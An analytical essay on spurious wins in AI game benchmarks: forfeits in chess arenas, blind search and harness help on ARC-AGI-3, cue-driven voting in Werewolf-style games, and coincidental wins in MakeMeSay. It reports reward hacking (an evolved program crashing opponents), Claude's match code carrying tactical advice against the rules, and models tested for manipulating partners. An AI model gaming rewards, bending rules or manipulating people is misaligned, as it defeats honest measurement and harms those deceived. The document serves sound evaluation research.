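Forfeits also decided much of the knockout tournament that launched Google and Kaggle's Game Arena in August 2025. Each of the eight models had four attempts to produce a legal move. PedroPinhata (2025), in *Grok 4 Dominates AI Chess Tournament Day 1*, reports that all four quarterfinals ended 4–0. OpenAI's o3 won its match because Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 failed to produce a legal move in four attempts in every game. No game in that match lasted more than eight moves. Kimi K2 followed known openings but faltered once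 the game left them, sometimes mistaking where pieces stood and sometimes getting their positions right but not how they moved.

Checkmates outnumbered forfeits in only one of the four quarterfinal matches. If every game ended in one or the other, at least 8 of the 16 games were forfeits. According to Chessdom's *o3 OpenAI wins Kaggle Game Arena AI Exhibition Chess*, o3 also won both its semifinal and the final 4–0, so a third of its twelve wins required only that it make legal moves for a few turns.

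The chessbenchllm logs contain even shorter games. On December 2, 2025, its random player won nine games against Llama 3.3 70B by forfeit, all within four moves. That day's log also lists ten forfeit wins for GPT-5.1-chat over Llama and two other models, all within seven moves. In a much longer game that month, Gemini 2.5 Pro forfeited to the random player on move 73.

By November 2026, the random player had won 1,458 of its 2,003 games. The site fixes the random player's rating at 400, the lowest on the chess site Lichess, and 70 of the 136 listed model versions were rated below that, some after only a few games. Wins over low-rated opponents earn few points, but an opponent's rating may be low because it made illegal moves rather than bad ones. Llama was rated −500, and only 54% of its moves were legal on the first attempt, so a win over it is little evidence that the winner plays chess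 well.

### Breakdowns without an illegal move

A model can win because its opponent's play collapsed, even when no one forfeits. An evaluator ran one game of Secret Hitler, in which a hidden minority tries to take over a government, using Claude Sonnet 4.5. The play was fairly good until one of the models wrongly concluded that the game was over, gave away crucial information and immediately lost. Nobody had made an illegal move, so a count of forfeits would have missed the mistake. One game cannot show how common this is.

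A player can also stop by resigning. If it resigns from a winning position, its opponent's win is as undeserved as a win by forfeit. *Finding the Move Is Not Winning the Game* (2026) describes *XiangqiBench*, which tests models on positions from xiangqi, or Chinese chess, that contain a forced checkmate. When the models could see the position, 18.4% of their failures were resignations. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, the share was 40.3%.

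A player can sometimes win by making its opponent crash. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) describes a 1997 class at the University of Texas at Austin in which students entered programs in a tournament of five-in-a-row tic-tac-toe on an unlimited board. One team used simulated evolution, repeatedly varying programs and keeping the ones that did best. The evolved player placed marks extremely far away. Opponents that tried to store a board large enough to include the new mark ran out of memory, crashed and lost. The process rewarded wins of any kind, and crashing the opponent was an easy way to get them. Training a language model on a reward that includes opponents' forfeits could encourage similar tactics.

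### Should forfeits count?

The main argument for counting forfeits is that reliability is part of competence. Someone who keeps moving a bishop like a knight does not know how to play chess, and the official rules also punish repeated illegal moves with a loss. Similarly, an assistant that handles a long task well but fails to submit the result has not completed the task. Kolasani and colleagues stated that measuring this ability was one of their aims.

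A player's good moves can also contribute to its opponent's forfeit. Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues counted each model's retries in chess. The best-performing Gemini model averaged fewer than 0.2 per game, while DeepSeek V3.2 and Claude Haiku 4.5 needed more than five and often more than ten. The same model needed more retries against stronger opponents. In games with many retries, usually only 10% to 20% of the retries came in the first half, and a common error was leaving the king in check. A player that creates difficult positions has therefore partly earned the forfeit. Discarding such games would also let a model avoid a deserved loss by forfeiting in a hopeless position.

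Many breakdowns, however, have little to do with the game. In LLM Chess, a model can always request the legal moves, yet most losses still came from failed replies. *ChessArena* (2025) similarly reports many forfeits by GPT-4.1 and other models that had been given a list of legal moves. Saplin describes a model that reached move 74 and then could not pick a valid move from a list of about ten. He suspected that it produced a familiar-looking move instead of one of the unusual ones on the list.

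The forfeit rate also depends on the evaluator's choices. When Kolasani and colleagues put the board and the legal moves directly into the prompt, so the model only had to move, o4-mini's score at low reasoning effort rose from 73.3% to 96.7% under the same rules and against the same opponent. Grok 3 Mini improved from 61.7% to 71.7%, a gain small enough to be luck over 30 games. In *XiangqiBench*, forfeits for invalid or missing actions made up 28.2% of failures when the models had a restricted view of the position, and less than 6% when they could see it. With the restricted view, Mistral Large 3 and MiniMax M2.5 each forfeited more than 300 of their 357 trials before playing a move.

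The arguments for counting forfeits are much better reasons to penalize the loser than to credit the winner, since even a player that moves at random can win by forfeit. But an ordinary Elo system lowers the loser's rating and raises the winner's. An evaluator who wants to keep the information about the loser without overrating the winner needs to record how each game ended.

### Estimating reliability and skill separately

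The LLM Chess leaderboard now uses two measures to separate playing skill from instruction-following. In a June 2026 version, Kolasani and colleagues plot each model's win rate, excluding losses caused by failing to follow instructions, against the average share of the game it completes before breaking down. The plot can distinguish a good player that often fails to finish from a bad player that never makes an illegal move.

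Excluding games that ended in a breakdown can reverse a ranking. Against the random player, DeepSeek-R1 broke down in 18 of 30 games, won 7 and drew 5, while o3-mini, at low reasoning effort, broke down in 11 of 30, won 3 and drew 16. With breakdowns counted as losses, R1 scored 31.7% and o3-mini 36.7%. In completed games alone, R1 scored 79% and o3-mini 58%.

*A Statistical Framework for Game-Based AI Evaluation*, from 2025, extends this separation to many games at once. Its data come from TextArena, a collection of text-based games with an online system in which models play each other and humans, which Guertler, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *TextArena*, introduced. The dataset covers 57 models, 30 games and about 38,000 matches. The statistical model first estimates the probability that a match ends prematurely, through a timeout or repeated invalid moves. It then estimates the probabilities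 of a win, a draw and a loss if the match does not end that way. The probability of winning through play is the product of two numbers:

P(win through play) = P(match is completed) × P(win, if completed)

In LLM Chess, R1 completed 12 of its 30 games and won 7, or 23% of all the games it played. o3-mini completed 19 of 30 and won 3, or 10%. R1 was less reliable than o3-mini but won a larger share of the games it completed.

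The 57 models form 1,596 possible pairs, which across 30 games makes 47,880 combinations of pair and game. The 38,000 matches average less than one per combination, far too few to estimate each probability separately. The framework therefore places every model and every game in a shared space with only a few dimensions, which represent underlying skills. Both parts of the calculation use this space, so results in one game help predict results in similar games. The skill profiles can also be used to compare and rank models, or to predict how well they solve mathematical problems.

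Separating the probabilities does not remove every bias, because completed games are not a random sample. R1 may have won some games quickly and broken down in the longer, harder ones. If so, its 79% overstates how well it would have done had it finished them all. A model that tends to break down in losing positions also has an inflated win rate among completed games. Evaluators can check for this by using a chess engine to assess whether the player was already losing at the time of each forfeit.

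## Winning by search, or with help from the software around the model

A single-player puzzle game has no opponent whose failure could give the model a win, and the model is unlikely to beat hard levels by luck. It can still win without understanding the game, either by trying actions until something works or because the software around it does the difficult part.

Wins by search and wins with help from the software around the model have both occurred in ARC-AGI-3, a set of 135 small puzzle games that the nonprofit ARC Prize Foundation launched in March 2026. According to the foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the instructions tell the player to win but don't explain what counts as winning or how the game works. The player sees a 64-by-64 grid of coloured cells and on each turn presses a key, undoes its last move or clicks a cell. A level ends when the game reaches a winning state, and later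 levels combine new mechanics with earlier ones. The designers left out numbers, letters and recognizable objects such as keys and flowers so that general knowledge would help as little as possible.

The foundation wants a win to show that the player explored the game, worked out its rules and goal, and planned a solution. To make sure people can do this, it kept only games that at least two of about ten first-time players completed.

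### How blind search wins

In summer 2025 the ARC Prize Foundation ran a month-long preview contest on three hidden games. Its *ARC-AGI-3 Preview Agent Competition* lists StochasticGoose, an entry from Tufa Labs, in first place with a score of 12.58% and 18 completed levels. Blind Squirrel came second with 6.71% and 13 levels. Each game had 8 to 10 levels, so StochasticGoose completed at least 60% of them. The score must therefore depend on something besides completed levels, probably the number of actions.

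StochasticGoose used a four-layer image-processing network that learned to predict which actions would change the picture. This helps in a game controlled by clicks, where the player can choose from 4,096 cells and perhaps only a few respond. But the picture changes just as much when a block slides into a dead end as when it slides toward its target, so the prediction contains no information about the goal. Blind Squirrel built a map of the screens it had seen and the actions that connected them. According to the foundation, both entries explored as many actions as they could so that they might reach a winning combination by chance.

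A more systematic search program, which used no language model or training, also took part in the contest. *Graph-Based Exploration for ARC-AGI-3 Interactive Reasoning Tasks* (Rudakov, Shock and Cowley, December 2025) describes how it worked. The program divides the picture into single-colour patches and treats each patch as one thing to click, which reduces thousands of possible clicks to a much smaller number. It ranks the patches in five tiers by how much they look like buttons. It ignores the bar that counts down the remaining moves, because otherwise every turn would look like a new situation.

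The program then records each state it reaches and each action it has tried there. If the current state has an untested action in the top tier, it picks one at random. If not, it takes the shortest known route to a state that has one. It moves on to the next tier only when it has no such actions left to test.

The contest rules allowed eight hours of play at ten steps per second, shared among three games, or up to 96,000 steps per game. With that much time, the program completed a median of 30 of the 52 levels in the three hidden games and three public ones. In the official evaluation, it completed only 12 hidden levels because a bug made it reset the game repeatedly, but it still ranked third. Without the bug, it completed a median of 16 hidden levels.

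Rudakov and colleagues also compared several players at 4,000 steps per game. On the hidden games, their program completed 10 levels and a random player completed 6. An entry built on OpenAI's GPT-4.1, which wrote code to interact with the games, completed 5. The GPT-4.1 figure comes from a single run, so the difference between 5 and 6 is too small to rank the two. But because a random player did about as well, completing five levels is not evidence that a model understood the games.

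The search program recorded where each tested action led from each state. It could not predict the effect of an untested action, and it did not carry what it had found to the next level. It could not identify the goal before reaching it. Its programmers supplied its assumptions about buttons and status bars. It failed from the third level of ls20 and the sixth level of ft09 onward, where there were too many states to explore. People can manage such levels because they reuse what they learned on earlier ones.

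### Tests against random play

For the 2026 version, the foundation tested every game with random players before accepting it. In a first run of up to 50,000 steps, the players were not supposed to beat any level. In a second run of 1,000,000 steps, they were allowed to beat only the introductory level. The foundation used another run of the same length to cover all levels and also check for crashes and other rare faults.

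The foundation's software also builds a graph of each level, much like the one Rudakov and colleagues used to play. Starting from the opening state, it follows the available actions, merges identical states and marks the ones that complete the level. If the graph is complete, the software can calculate exactly how often a random player would win. If the level is too large to graph completely, it can still put bounds on that probability. The foundation set a limit of one random win in 10,000 attempts.

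A random player has exactly a 1 in 355 chance of winning the first level of ls20, which was already in the 2025 preview. That is far above the limit, but first levels serve as tutorials, and the foundation accepts that a random player may occasionally complete one.

Both probabilities look small until a player makes many attempts. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, the chance of at least one win in n attempts is

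1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If a random player has a 1 in 355 chance of winning a level on each attempt, its chance of winning at least once in 1,000 attempts is 1 − (354/355)¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 94%. At the limit of 1 in 10,000, the chance is about 10% after 1,000 attempts and 63% after 10,000, so a random player can beat even such a level if it gets enough attempts.

A player that remembers which keys it has tried needs far fewer attempts than one that presses keys at random. Suppose a level requires seven correct key presses in a row, with four keys to choose from, and any mistake sends the player back to the start. A random player succeeds on average in one of 4⁷ = 16,384 attempts, so the level meets the limit. The player that remembers makes at most three mistakes at each of the seven points, and after each mistake it repeats the correct presses it already knows. It needs 49 key presses on average and never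 more than 91, even if it has no idea what the keys do.

### Charging for every action

The scoring rule is therefore a more important defence against search than the random tests. It compares the number of actions a player takes with a human baseline. The baseline is the median among the first-time players who completed the level, or the slower of the middle two if their number is even. In the current version, described in ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Scoring Methodology*, the formula for a completed level is

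level score = min(1.15, (human actions ÷ player's actions)²)

If the human baseline is 10 actions, a player that takes 100 actions scores (10 ÷ 100)² = 0.01, or 1%, and one that takes 20 actions scores 25%. In the example with seven key presses, a search that took 49 presses would score about 4% against the same baseline.

Only actions that affect the game count, not reasoning or running code. A player that has worked out the rules can therefore simulate the game and search for a solution there without adding to its action count. Unlike blind search, this requires knowing in advance what an action will do.

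The foundation's current scoring page caps each level's score at 115%, applying the cap after squaring the ratio of human actions to player actions. The cap prevents a shortcut on one level from dominating the result. If people need 20 actions and a player finishes in 2, the uncapped score would be 10,000%. The foundation's April report is inconsistent about the cap. Its text gives 115% as the maximum, but its formula limits the ratio to 1.15 before squaring it, which would allow a score of about 132%.

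Until April 14, 2026, the cap was 100% and the baseline was the second-best human, according to ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Toolkit Changelog* (2026). ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* gives two reasons for the change. On at least one level, an unlucky early choice made the minimum number of actions unreachable. A player that easily beat the baseline on most levels also fell short of 100% if it did slightly worse than the baseline on one. The new rule lets good levels compensate for a weak one, so a score of 100% no longer guarantees human efficiency on every level.

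Within a game, each level's weight is proportional to its number. In a game with five levels, the first has a weight of 1/15 and the last 5/15. The game score cannot exceed the combined weight of the completed levels, so a player that completes only the first four gets at most (1 + 2 + 3 + 4) ÷ 15 = 66.7%, however efficiently it plays. A player that completes only the first level, the tutorial, gets at most 6.7%. The final score is the average over all games.

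Official tests also limit the player to five times the human baseline number of actions per level. The player that needed 100 actions instead of 10 would have to stop after 50 and would score zero. The foundation introduced this budget to save money, since a full test can cost tens of thousands of dollars, but it also makes it much harder to win by blind search. Even without the budget, a search that takes thousands of steps per level now earns almost nothing.

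The formula can also penalize players who understand the game but explore slowly. The penalty is steep, but a player that takes 50% more actions than the baseline still gets 44%, and several models have scored in the middle of the range. In a forum comment, momom2 therefore goes too far in objecting that the score is close to a yes-or-no measure of whether a player matches the best humans, especially now that the baseline is the median. The foundation says that people can solve every game, but scoring 100% is much harder than that might suggest. OpenAI estimates from the gameplay logs that the average human tester would score 48% on the public games.

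### What a harness can add

At launch, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 led the official leaderboard with 0.5%. The foundation gave all models the same short prompt and no tools. Opus 4.6 did far better with other harnesses.

Researchers at Duke University built a harness that lets the model write Python code to search and process the record of its own actions. They developed it on three public games, where the model needed about as many actions as people did. The foundation then tested the harness on the other public games, which the researchers had not seen. Opus 4.6 scored 0% without the harness and 97.1% with it on a variant of the game tr87, but scored 0% both with and without it on bp35.

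The harness carried over to at least one new game, since tr87 was not one of the three games used in development, but it did not carry over to all new games. This example does not support the foundation's stronger conclusion that a harness's success on familiar games clearly fails to carry over to new ones. People also found bp35 harder than tr87, and in the foundation's human tests, 2 of 14 players completed bp35, compared with 6 of 12 for tr87. The tr87 result does show that Opus 4.6 could read the grid and submit moves, so its 0% without the harness had some other cause.

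The AI company Symbolica (2026) used a different design, in which a coordinating agent never acts in the game directly. It delegates tasks to other agents, which report back in short summaries, so the coordinator doesn't have to process the full record of the game. Opus 4.6 scored 36.08% on the public games with this harness at a cost of $1,005, compared with 0.25% at a cost of $8,900 without it.

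Tufa Labs, which won the preview contest by search in 2025, then used a language model with a similar harness. In June 2026 it led the new contest with a small open model that plays by writing and running Python, an approach ARC Prize compares to the Duke harness. According to Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*, it went on to win with 72.56%. This figure is not comparable with the earlier 12.58% because the hidden games and the scoring had changed since the preview.

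A harness can also win without using the model's judgement at all. To demonstrate this, the foundation published one that scores 100% on the public games by replaying moves recorded from people. Any model would get the same result with it.

Help can also come from a stronger model. Bedi (2026) reports in *100% on the ARC-AGI-3 public set* that an agent running GPT-5.6 won all 183 levels of the 25 public games. Google's Gemini 3.7 Flash then scored 96.42% using manuals that GPT-5.6 had written. Gemini still had to apply the instructions, but its score is poor evidence that it could have discovered the rules by itself. The ARC Prize Foundation keeps public-game scores off its official leaderboard because it cannot rule out this kind of preparation.

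### When the harness forgets

A harness can also make a model look worse than it is. OpenAI investigated why its GPT-5.6 Sol scored only 7.8% in the official test. In *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), the company reports that the official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action. The model could see its past moves and some brief notes, but not the plans behind those moves, so it had to work out the game again on each turn.

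The harness also dropped the oldest messages once the history exceeded 175,000 characters. Since a picture has 4,096 cells, the history could hold about 40 pictures at most. On a long level, the model would lose the early experiments that had shown it how the game worked.

OpenAI turned on two settings that it uses in its own products. One keeps the model's reasoning from one turn to the next, and the other, called *compaction*, summarizes the history when it gets too long. With both on, the model's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it produced about a sixth as much text.

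The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* compares GPT-5.6 Sol's 38.3% with Claude Opus 5's 30.2%. The comparison is unsound because OpenAI used public games, while official scores come from hidden ones. ARC Prize described the public games as easier in its April report, but its current testing policy describes them as harder than the hidden games it uses for its leaderboard.

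The Decoder reports that Chollet responded by distinguishing between two kinds of harness. He rejected those built for the benchmark or containing knowledge of its format. He accepted general settings that any customer could use, as long as the evaluator reported the settings and the cost. He acknowledged that using different settings for different companies could make comparisons less fair.

By September 2026, the ARC Prize Foundation was testing some models with two harnesses. The Standard harness is the same for every company and lets a model carry forward notes it chooses to keep. The Provider Adapter harness uses the company's own features to preserve the model's reasoning between turns and compact long histories. The foundation's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with the Standard harness and 99.9% with the Provider Adapter harness.

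In November, GPT-6.2 Astra became the first model to reach 100%, again with the adapted setup. It scored 70.3% on the standard setup. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz quotes both figures from ARC Prize in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*. In *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*, also from November, he reports that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 79% on the standard setup. Faisal's report on the foundation's December results gives 81.2% for that model.

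| Model | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 79% or 81.2% | – |

Claude Fable 5.2 leads on the standard setup, but GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4 Argon both score much higher with their adapters than Fable does without one, so the table doesn't show which model is best at working out unfamiliar games. The results suggest that lost reasoning explains much of the gap between the two columns. With the Standard harness, GPT-6 Astra's score rose from 38.6% at medium reasoning effort to 62.7% at the maximum; thinking harder on each turn may have partly made up for what the model had forgotten. With the adapter, it scored above 98% at every setting from medium to maximum.

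Blind search is an unlikely explanation for GPT-6 Astra's results. ARC Prize found that the model used fewer actions than the median human tester on 96% of levels. The model also wrote down the rules of the games in its own shorthand. In *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, the cognitive scientist Marcus (2026) quotes ARC Prize's example from the game s5i5, where the model recorded the lengths of the mechanisms and matched each operation to a control. He considers the result impressive but thinks the main open question is how robust the ability is.

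### A Mortal Kombat match restarted over one line of code

A match on the YouTube channel Bears Gaming Den in December 2026 raised the same issue on a smaller scale. Claude Opus 5.5 played GPT-6.2 Astra at the fighting game Mortal Kombat II. According to an account on Freedom Bunker, the software froze the game five times per second of play and sent both models the same screenshot and the fighters' health and positions. Each model had up to 20 seconds to reply with its next button presses. Before the match, each model had written its own program to describe the fight and press the buttons, and had improved it after two practice games.

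The rules allowed these programs to extract facts and carry out moves, but required that "the model alone chooses the moves". A few minutes into the final, a referee program working for GPT flagged a line in Claude's code for making part of the tactical choice. Whenever Claude's fighter caught the opponent with a spear, the code instructed the model to "walk forward 3 frames, then uppercut", a combination Claude had measured at 40 points of damage during practice.

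Claude's own referee program agreed. The organizer replaced the advice with plain facts, such as that the spear had landed and the opponent was dizzy, then restarted the final. GPT's program had never given such advice, so it needed no change. Claude then won all six games, three with each character.

The advice was evidently not necessary for Claude to win. If the players had been equally good, Claude would have won all six games only 1 time in 64. Forfeits don't explain the result either, since GPT gave only three invalid or late answers in 3,147 decisions. But the 6–0 score reflects both the models and their programs. Claude had spent about twice as long as GPT on preparation, and its program still selected which facts to show the model. A message that the opponent is dizzy and within reach makes it easier to choose a move, even though it doesn't name one.

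### Whether the harness's work should count as the model's

In its April report, the foundation argued for excluding such help because it wanted to measure the general intelligence of AI systems, not the human intelligence that went into a program for these games. Human testers start without strategies or special tools, and the foundation expects that a truly general AI would not need them either. Using the same setup for every model also makes the models easier to compare. *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model* (Constantin, 2026) applies this view to GPT-6 Astra's 99.9% score.

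OpenAI answers that nobody can test a model without a harness. Discarding the model's reasoning after each move is also a design choice, and a strange one for a model that learned to work with that reasoning available. Companies and their customers use models with memory, so a test without memory is less informative about what they will get. The comparison with people also supports OpenAI, because a human tester remembers what they were thinking one move earlier.

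Evaluators can resolve much of the disagreement by asking how well a player without the intended skill would do in the same harness. In the harness that replays human moves, such a player would win every level, so a win is no evidence of skill. In a harness that only preserves the player's own reasoning, a random player would still play at random and gain nothing. High scores with the Provider Adapter are therefore good evidence about the model, provided that the adapter adds only memory. ARC Prize cannot fully check this because it cannot read the preserved reasoning. But memory alone does not produce a score near 100%, since GPT-5.6 Sol, a weaker model, scored only 38.3% on the public games with OpenAI's two settings, which do much the same thing as the adapter.

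Claude's line of code falls between these cases. Even a weak model could have followed the advice and done 40 points of damage after every successful spear, but Claude had discovered the combination and written the code itself. Whether the advice should count depends on what the evaluator wants to measure. Code that Claude wrote from its own experience is part of the evidence that it can learn to play the game, but the same code makes it harder to judge whether Claude chooses well during a fight.

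*Continual Harness*, a system Karten describes, takes the first approach further by letting the model store memories, write reusable skills and revise its own instructions while it plays. In earlier tests on Pokémon games, the model began with no memories and no hand-made tools. A harness like this may end up containing detailed strategies, but the model deserves most of the credit for them, which isn't true of strategies that a human engineer adds beforehand.

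The boundary between model and harness moves over time. The foundation notes that step-by-step reasoning began as an addition to GPT-3 by outside researchers, and that OpenAI later built it into its o1 model. It expects the best ideas from current harnesses to be built into models too. In an official test, abilities once attributed to the harness would then count as the model's.

Training can also give a model more specific help. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* notes that Anthropic developed Claude Opus 5 after the format of ARC-AGI-3 had become public. Its official score there, 30.2%, was nearly four times the previous record, but it improved much less over its predecessor, Opus 4.8, on Witness, a private set of interactive puzzle games by Guanghan Ning. In one Witness game with common mechanics, Opus 5 stated the hidden rules before making its first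 move, so it must have recognized or guessed them. In another game that combined rules in a less familiar way, it scored below Opus 4.8. Ning considers this consistent with training on similar puzzles, although his results cannot show what data Anthropic used. A simpler harness would not remove an advantage gained in training, because that advantage is part of the model.

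## Winning social and word games on the wrong cue

A model that gets no help from its harness can still win by reacting to the wrong cue. This happens easily in conversational games, where the player has to spot a liar, steer a partner toward a word or work out what a partner has in mind. An easier cue, such as an unusual writing style, may lead to the same result. The win condition covers only the result, so a player who relied on the easier cue gets full credit.

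In ordinary Werewolf, every suspicious remark points toward the werewolves, so a villager who works out what each player wants will often vote the same way as one who just picks whoever sounds most suspicious. Mittal (2026) calls this the *cue-sufficiency problem* in *Triadic Werewolf*. If both villagers win equally often, a win is no evidence that the winner reasoned about anyone's motives.

### Carrot-Parsnip and its baseline

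Carrot-Parsnip reduces the search for a liar to a conversation and one vote. One of the five players is the Parsnip, and only that player knows it. The other four are Carrots. The players speak in three rounds, with the software reshuffling the order each time, and then vote. Anyone with at least three votes is eliminated. The Carrots win if the Parsnip is eliminated, and otherwise the Parsnip wins. There are no earlier votes or inspections of players, so the Carrots have only the conversation to go on.

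In 250 games among copies of GPT-4o mini, the Carrots won 63, or 25.2%. They voted out one of their own in 166 games and nobody in 21. The game's designer compared the win rate with a baseline of 20%, the rate at which the Carrots would win if the group always voted out one player at random. If their true win rate were 20%, they would win 63 or more of 250 games about 2.6% of the time.

The 20% baseline assumes that the players can agree. If all five voted independently and at random, the Parsnip would get at least three votes in only 5.8% of games. GPT-4o mini did far better, mostly because its players voted together, which takes no skill at finding liars. Its groups failed to agree in 21 games. In the 229 games where they voted someone out, it was the Parsnip 27.5% of the time, and luck alone would produce a share that high only about 0.4% of the time.

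The baseline also assumes that the group is equally likely to eliminate any player, but a Carrot knows that it is not the Parsnip. If a Carrot accuses one of the other four at random and everyone follows, the Parsnip is eliminated 25% of the time even if nobody can detect it, and 27.5% is not clearly better than that. The figure drops to 20% if the Parsnip makes a fifth of the accusations, which it probably did, since the designer found Parsnips rather too eager to accuse. GPT-4o mini may have had a slight ability to find the liar, but these games are weak evidence for it.

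In early tests, the players had agreed because they tended to vote out whoever spoke last in the first round. Their reason, that this player "hasn't said anything yet", had nothing to do with lying. The software chose the speaking order at random, so Carrots who followed this cue would still have won about 20% of their games. The designer told players not to draw conclusions about anyone who had not yet had a turn, and the habit seemed to disappear.

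### Games without a liar

A tournament of five models produced a much more impressive result. Grok 4.1 Fast won 39 of its 50 games as the Carrots, or 78%, while the other four models won between 22% and 32%. (The published table has these numbers under the Parsnip heading, but the designer's discussion and GPT-4o mini's earlier results make sense only if the two headings are reversed.)

In 40 of Grok's 50 games, however, four copies of Grok faced a Parsnip played by a different model. A group that could only recognize unfamiliar writing would win all 40. It would also win about 2 of the 10 games in which Grok filled every seat, for a win rate of 84%, higher than Grok's own. Patel's Clocktower test filled its teams in a similar way.

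To test whether Grok was reacting to style, the designer added a version of the game in which all five players were Carrots and won by eliminating nobody. Four Groks and one Claude Haiku 3 played 50 games of each version, and Haiku was the Parsnip in every game that had one. The players knew that both versions were equally likely, but not which one they were playing.

| Result of the vote | Haiku was the Parsnip | Haiku was an honest Carrot |
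|---|---|---|
| Haiku went out | 23 | 5 |
| A Grok went out | 2 | 0 |
| Nobody went out | 24 | 44 |

The published results cover 49 of the 50 games in each version. Haiku wrote in its usual style in both, so a group that reacted only to style would have voted it out about equally often. Instead, the group voted Haiku out in 46% of the games in which it was the Parsnip and 10% of those in which it was honest. Chance would produce a gap this large less than once in a thousand tries, so style cannot be the whole explanation.

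Style probably still played a part. All five players voted out in the all-Carrot games were Haiku, which would happen 1 time in 3,125 if the group had chosen at random. Another control could keep Haiku honest and make one of the Groks the Parsnip. If the group still voted out Haiku, style would be outweighing the evidence of lying.

Claude Sonnet 4.5's results are also evidence against the idea that players vote on writing style alone. Sonnet won all 20 of its games as the Parsnip against Grok, under two slightly different sets of rules. A group that reliably voted out the player whose writing style differed would have caught Sonnet every time, unless Sonnet wrote much like Grok.

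The control does not show what Grok noticed about the Parsnip. The designer read a sample of transcripts and concluded that Parsnips lose mainly because they cast suspicion on others without good evidence. A Carrot could exploit this with a simple rule, such as voting for whoever makes the first baseless accusation, without considering what the accuser knows or wants. A Parsnip could also give itself away by sounding too sure that the game contains a Parsnip, since the Carrots in these 100 games did not know this for certain.

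### Wording and suspicion in Werewolf

Werewolf players also give away their roles through their wording. In *Tells of a Lying Machine*, Cui, Yang and colleagues (2026) analysed 5,404 public statements from 150 games of Chinese Werewolf among 12 models. They compared ordinary werewolves with ordinary villagers, because a player with a special role, such as the seer, has different things to talk about. After adjustment for model and length, the werewolves used more words expressing certainty and more expressing uncertainty. An apparent increase in their emotional language came almost entirely from one word, *tai* ("too"), as in "too much of a coincidence". Without that word, the difference fell from 0.139 to 0.002 dictionary matches per 100 words.

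Five language models guessed whether a speaker was a werewolf or a villager from a single statement, after seeing two labelled examples from each side. They were right 60.8% to 70.2% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. At 65% accuracy, one statement shifts the odds that its speaker is a werewolf by a factor of nearly 2 (0.65 ÷ 0.35). A villager could therefore vote better than chance without tracking accusations, votes or changes in anyone's story.

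Part of the difference may come from the instructions that assign the roles. Cui and colleagues gave six models the same public conversation to continue, once as an ordinary villager and once as a werewolf who had to speak like a villager. The models used more expressions of certainty as werewolves. Nobody checked whether the statements were false, so the added certainty is a sign of having the werewolf role rather than of lying.

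A model's stated reasons don't reliably show which cue it used. In *Hidden in Plain Text* (2026), GPT-4-Turbo read records of Mafia, a game much like Werewolf, and named the two likely killers. In one example, it cited both what the players had said and how they had voted. When the killers blended in well, it sometimes gave flimsy reasons. Evaluators learn more about which cue a model uses by changing the game so that the suspected cue becomes misleading.

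Mittal added a Jester, who wins only if the other players vote to exile it and so tries to look suspicious. The game has ten players: six villagers, a doctor who sides with them, two werewolves and the Jester. A villager who votes for the most suspicious player may help the Jester win. When GPT-4.1 played every role, the villagers won about 35% of games. When a seventh villager replaced the Jester, the villagers won all 11 games.

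The cue may not account for the whole gap between 35% and 100%. The Jester gives the villagers another way to lose, so even villagers who reasoned well would win less often. Without results from skilled human players, we can't tell how much less. Eleven straight wins are also consistent with a true win rate as low as about 75%.

The werewolves' votes are more telling. They know who their partner is, so they know that a suspicious player outside their team is either the Jester or an innocent player. They lose if the Jester is exiled, yet GPT-4.1's werewolves helped to exile the Jester on the first day in 60% to 70% of games. A random choice among the eight players outside their team would pick the Jester only one time in eight. A werewolf can't be certain who the Jester is and benefits when an ordinary villager is exiled, so Mittal slightly overstates the case in calling such a vote strictly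 self-defeating. Still, a werewolf that considered why a player was acting so suspiciously would probably vote for the Jester less often.

### MakeMeSay and words that come up by themselves

MakeMeSay is supposed to measure manipulation. Google DeepMind introduced the method in 2023, and OpenAI later adapted it. One model, the manipulator, receives a secret codeword and tries to get its partner to say it during an ordinary conversation. OpenAI's *o1 system card* (2024) gives "combat", "exhausted" and "crate" as examples. The partner, a model playing a human, learns about the game only at the end and then must guess the codeword.

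The manipulator wins if the partner says the word first and then cannot identify it. It loses if the partner never says the word, or says it and then identifies it. If the manipulator says the word first, that counts as a rule violation.

But the partner may say the word by coincidence. Suppose it writes 1,500 words over the whole conversation. A codeword that makes up 20 of every million words in such conversations has about a 3% chance of appearing at least once, and one that makes up 500 of every million has a 53% chance. If nobody steered the conversation toward the word, the partner also has no suspicious moment to remember and will probably guess wrong, which satisfies the other half of the win condition.

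The UK AI Security Institute's version of *MakeMeSay* treats common words as easy and rare ones as hard, and it uses medium and hard words by default. This makes coincidental wins less likely, but evaluators still need to know how often they happen.

The most direct way to find out how often partners say the codeword by coincidence would be to run the same conversations without a manipulator. Neither OpenAI's system cards for o1 and o3-mini nor the UK AISI documentation reports such a control. Evaluators could also estimate the rate from games they have already played. If a test has 50 codewords, they can search each conversation for the 49 that its manipulator was not trying to elicit. If each of these words comes up in 5% of conversations on average, a 40% win rate is eight times what coincidence would produce, but if the average is 25%, it is only 1.6 times as high.

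The best-known results are now old. UK AISI gives OpenAI's win rates as 30% for GPT-4o and 40% for both o1-mini and o1, from 1,600 games per model. OpenAI said the o1 series did roughly 20% better than GPT-4o and suggested that more intelligent models succeed more often. OpenAI's *o3-mini system card*, from January 2025, reports 73% for a version of o3-mini without safety training.

TakeOverBench's *Persuasion & manipulation* lists scores from 0% to 60% for seven other models. GPT-4o mini scored 50% there, while OpenAI reported 30% for the larger GPT-4o, so the two sets of games probably differed in partners, codewords or number of games.

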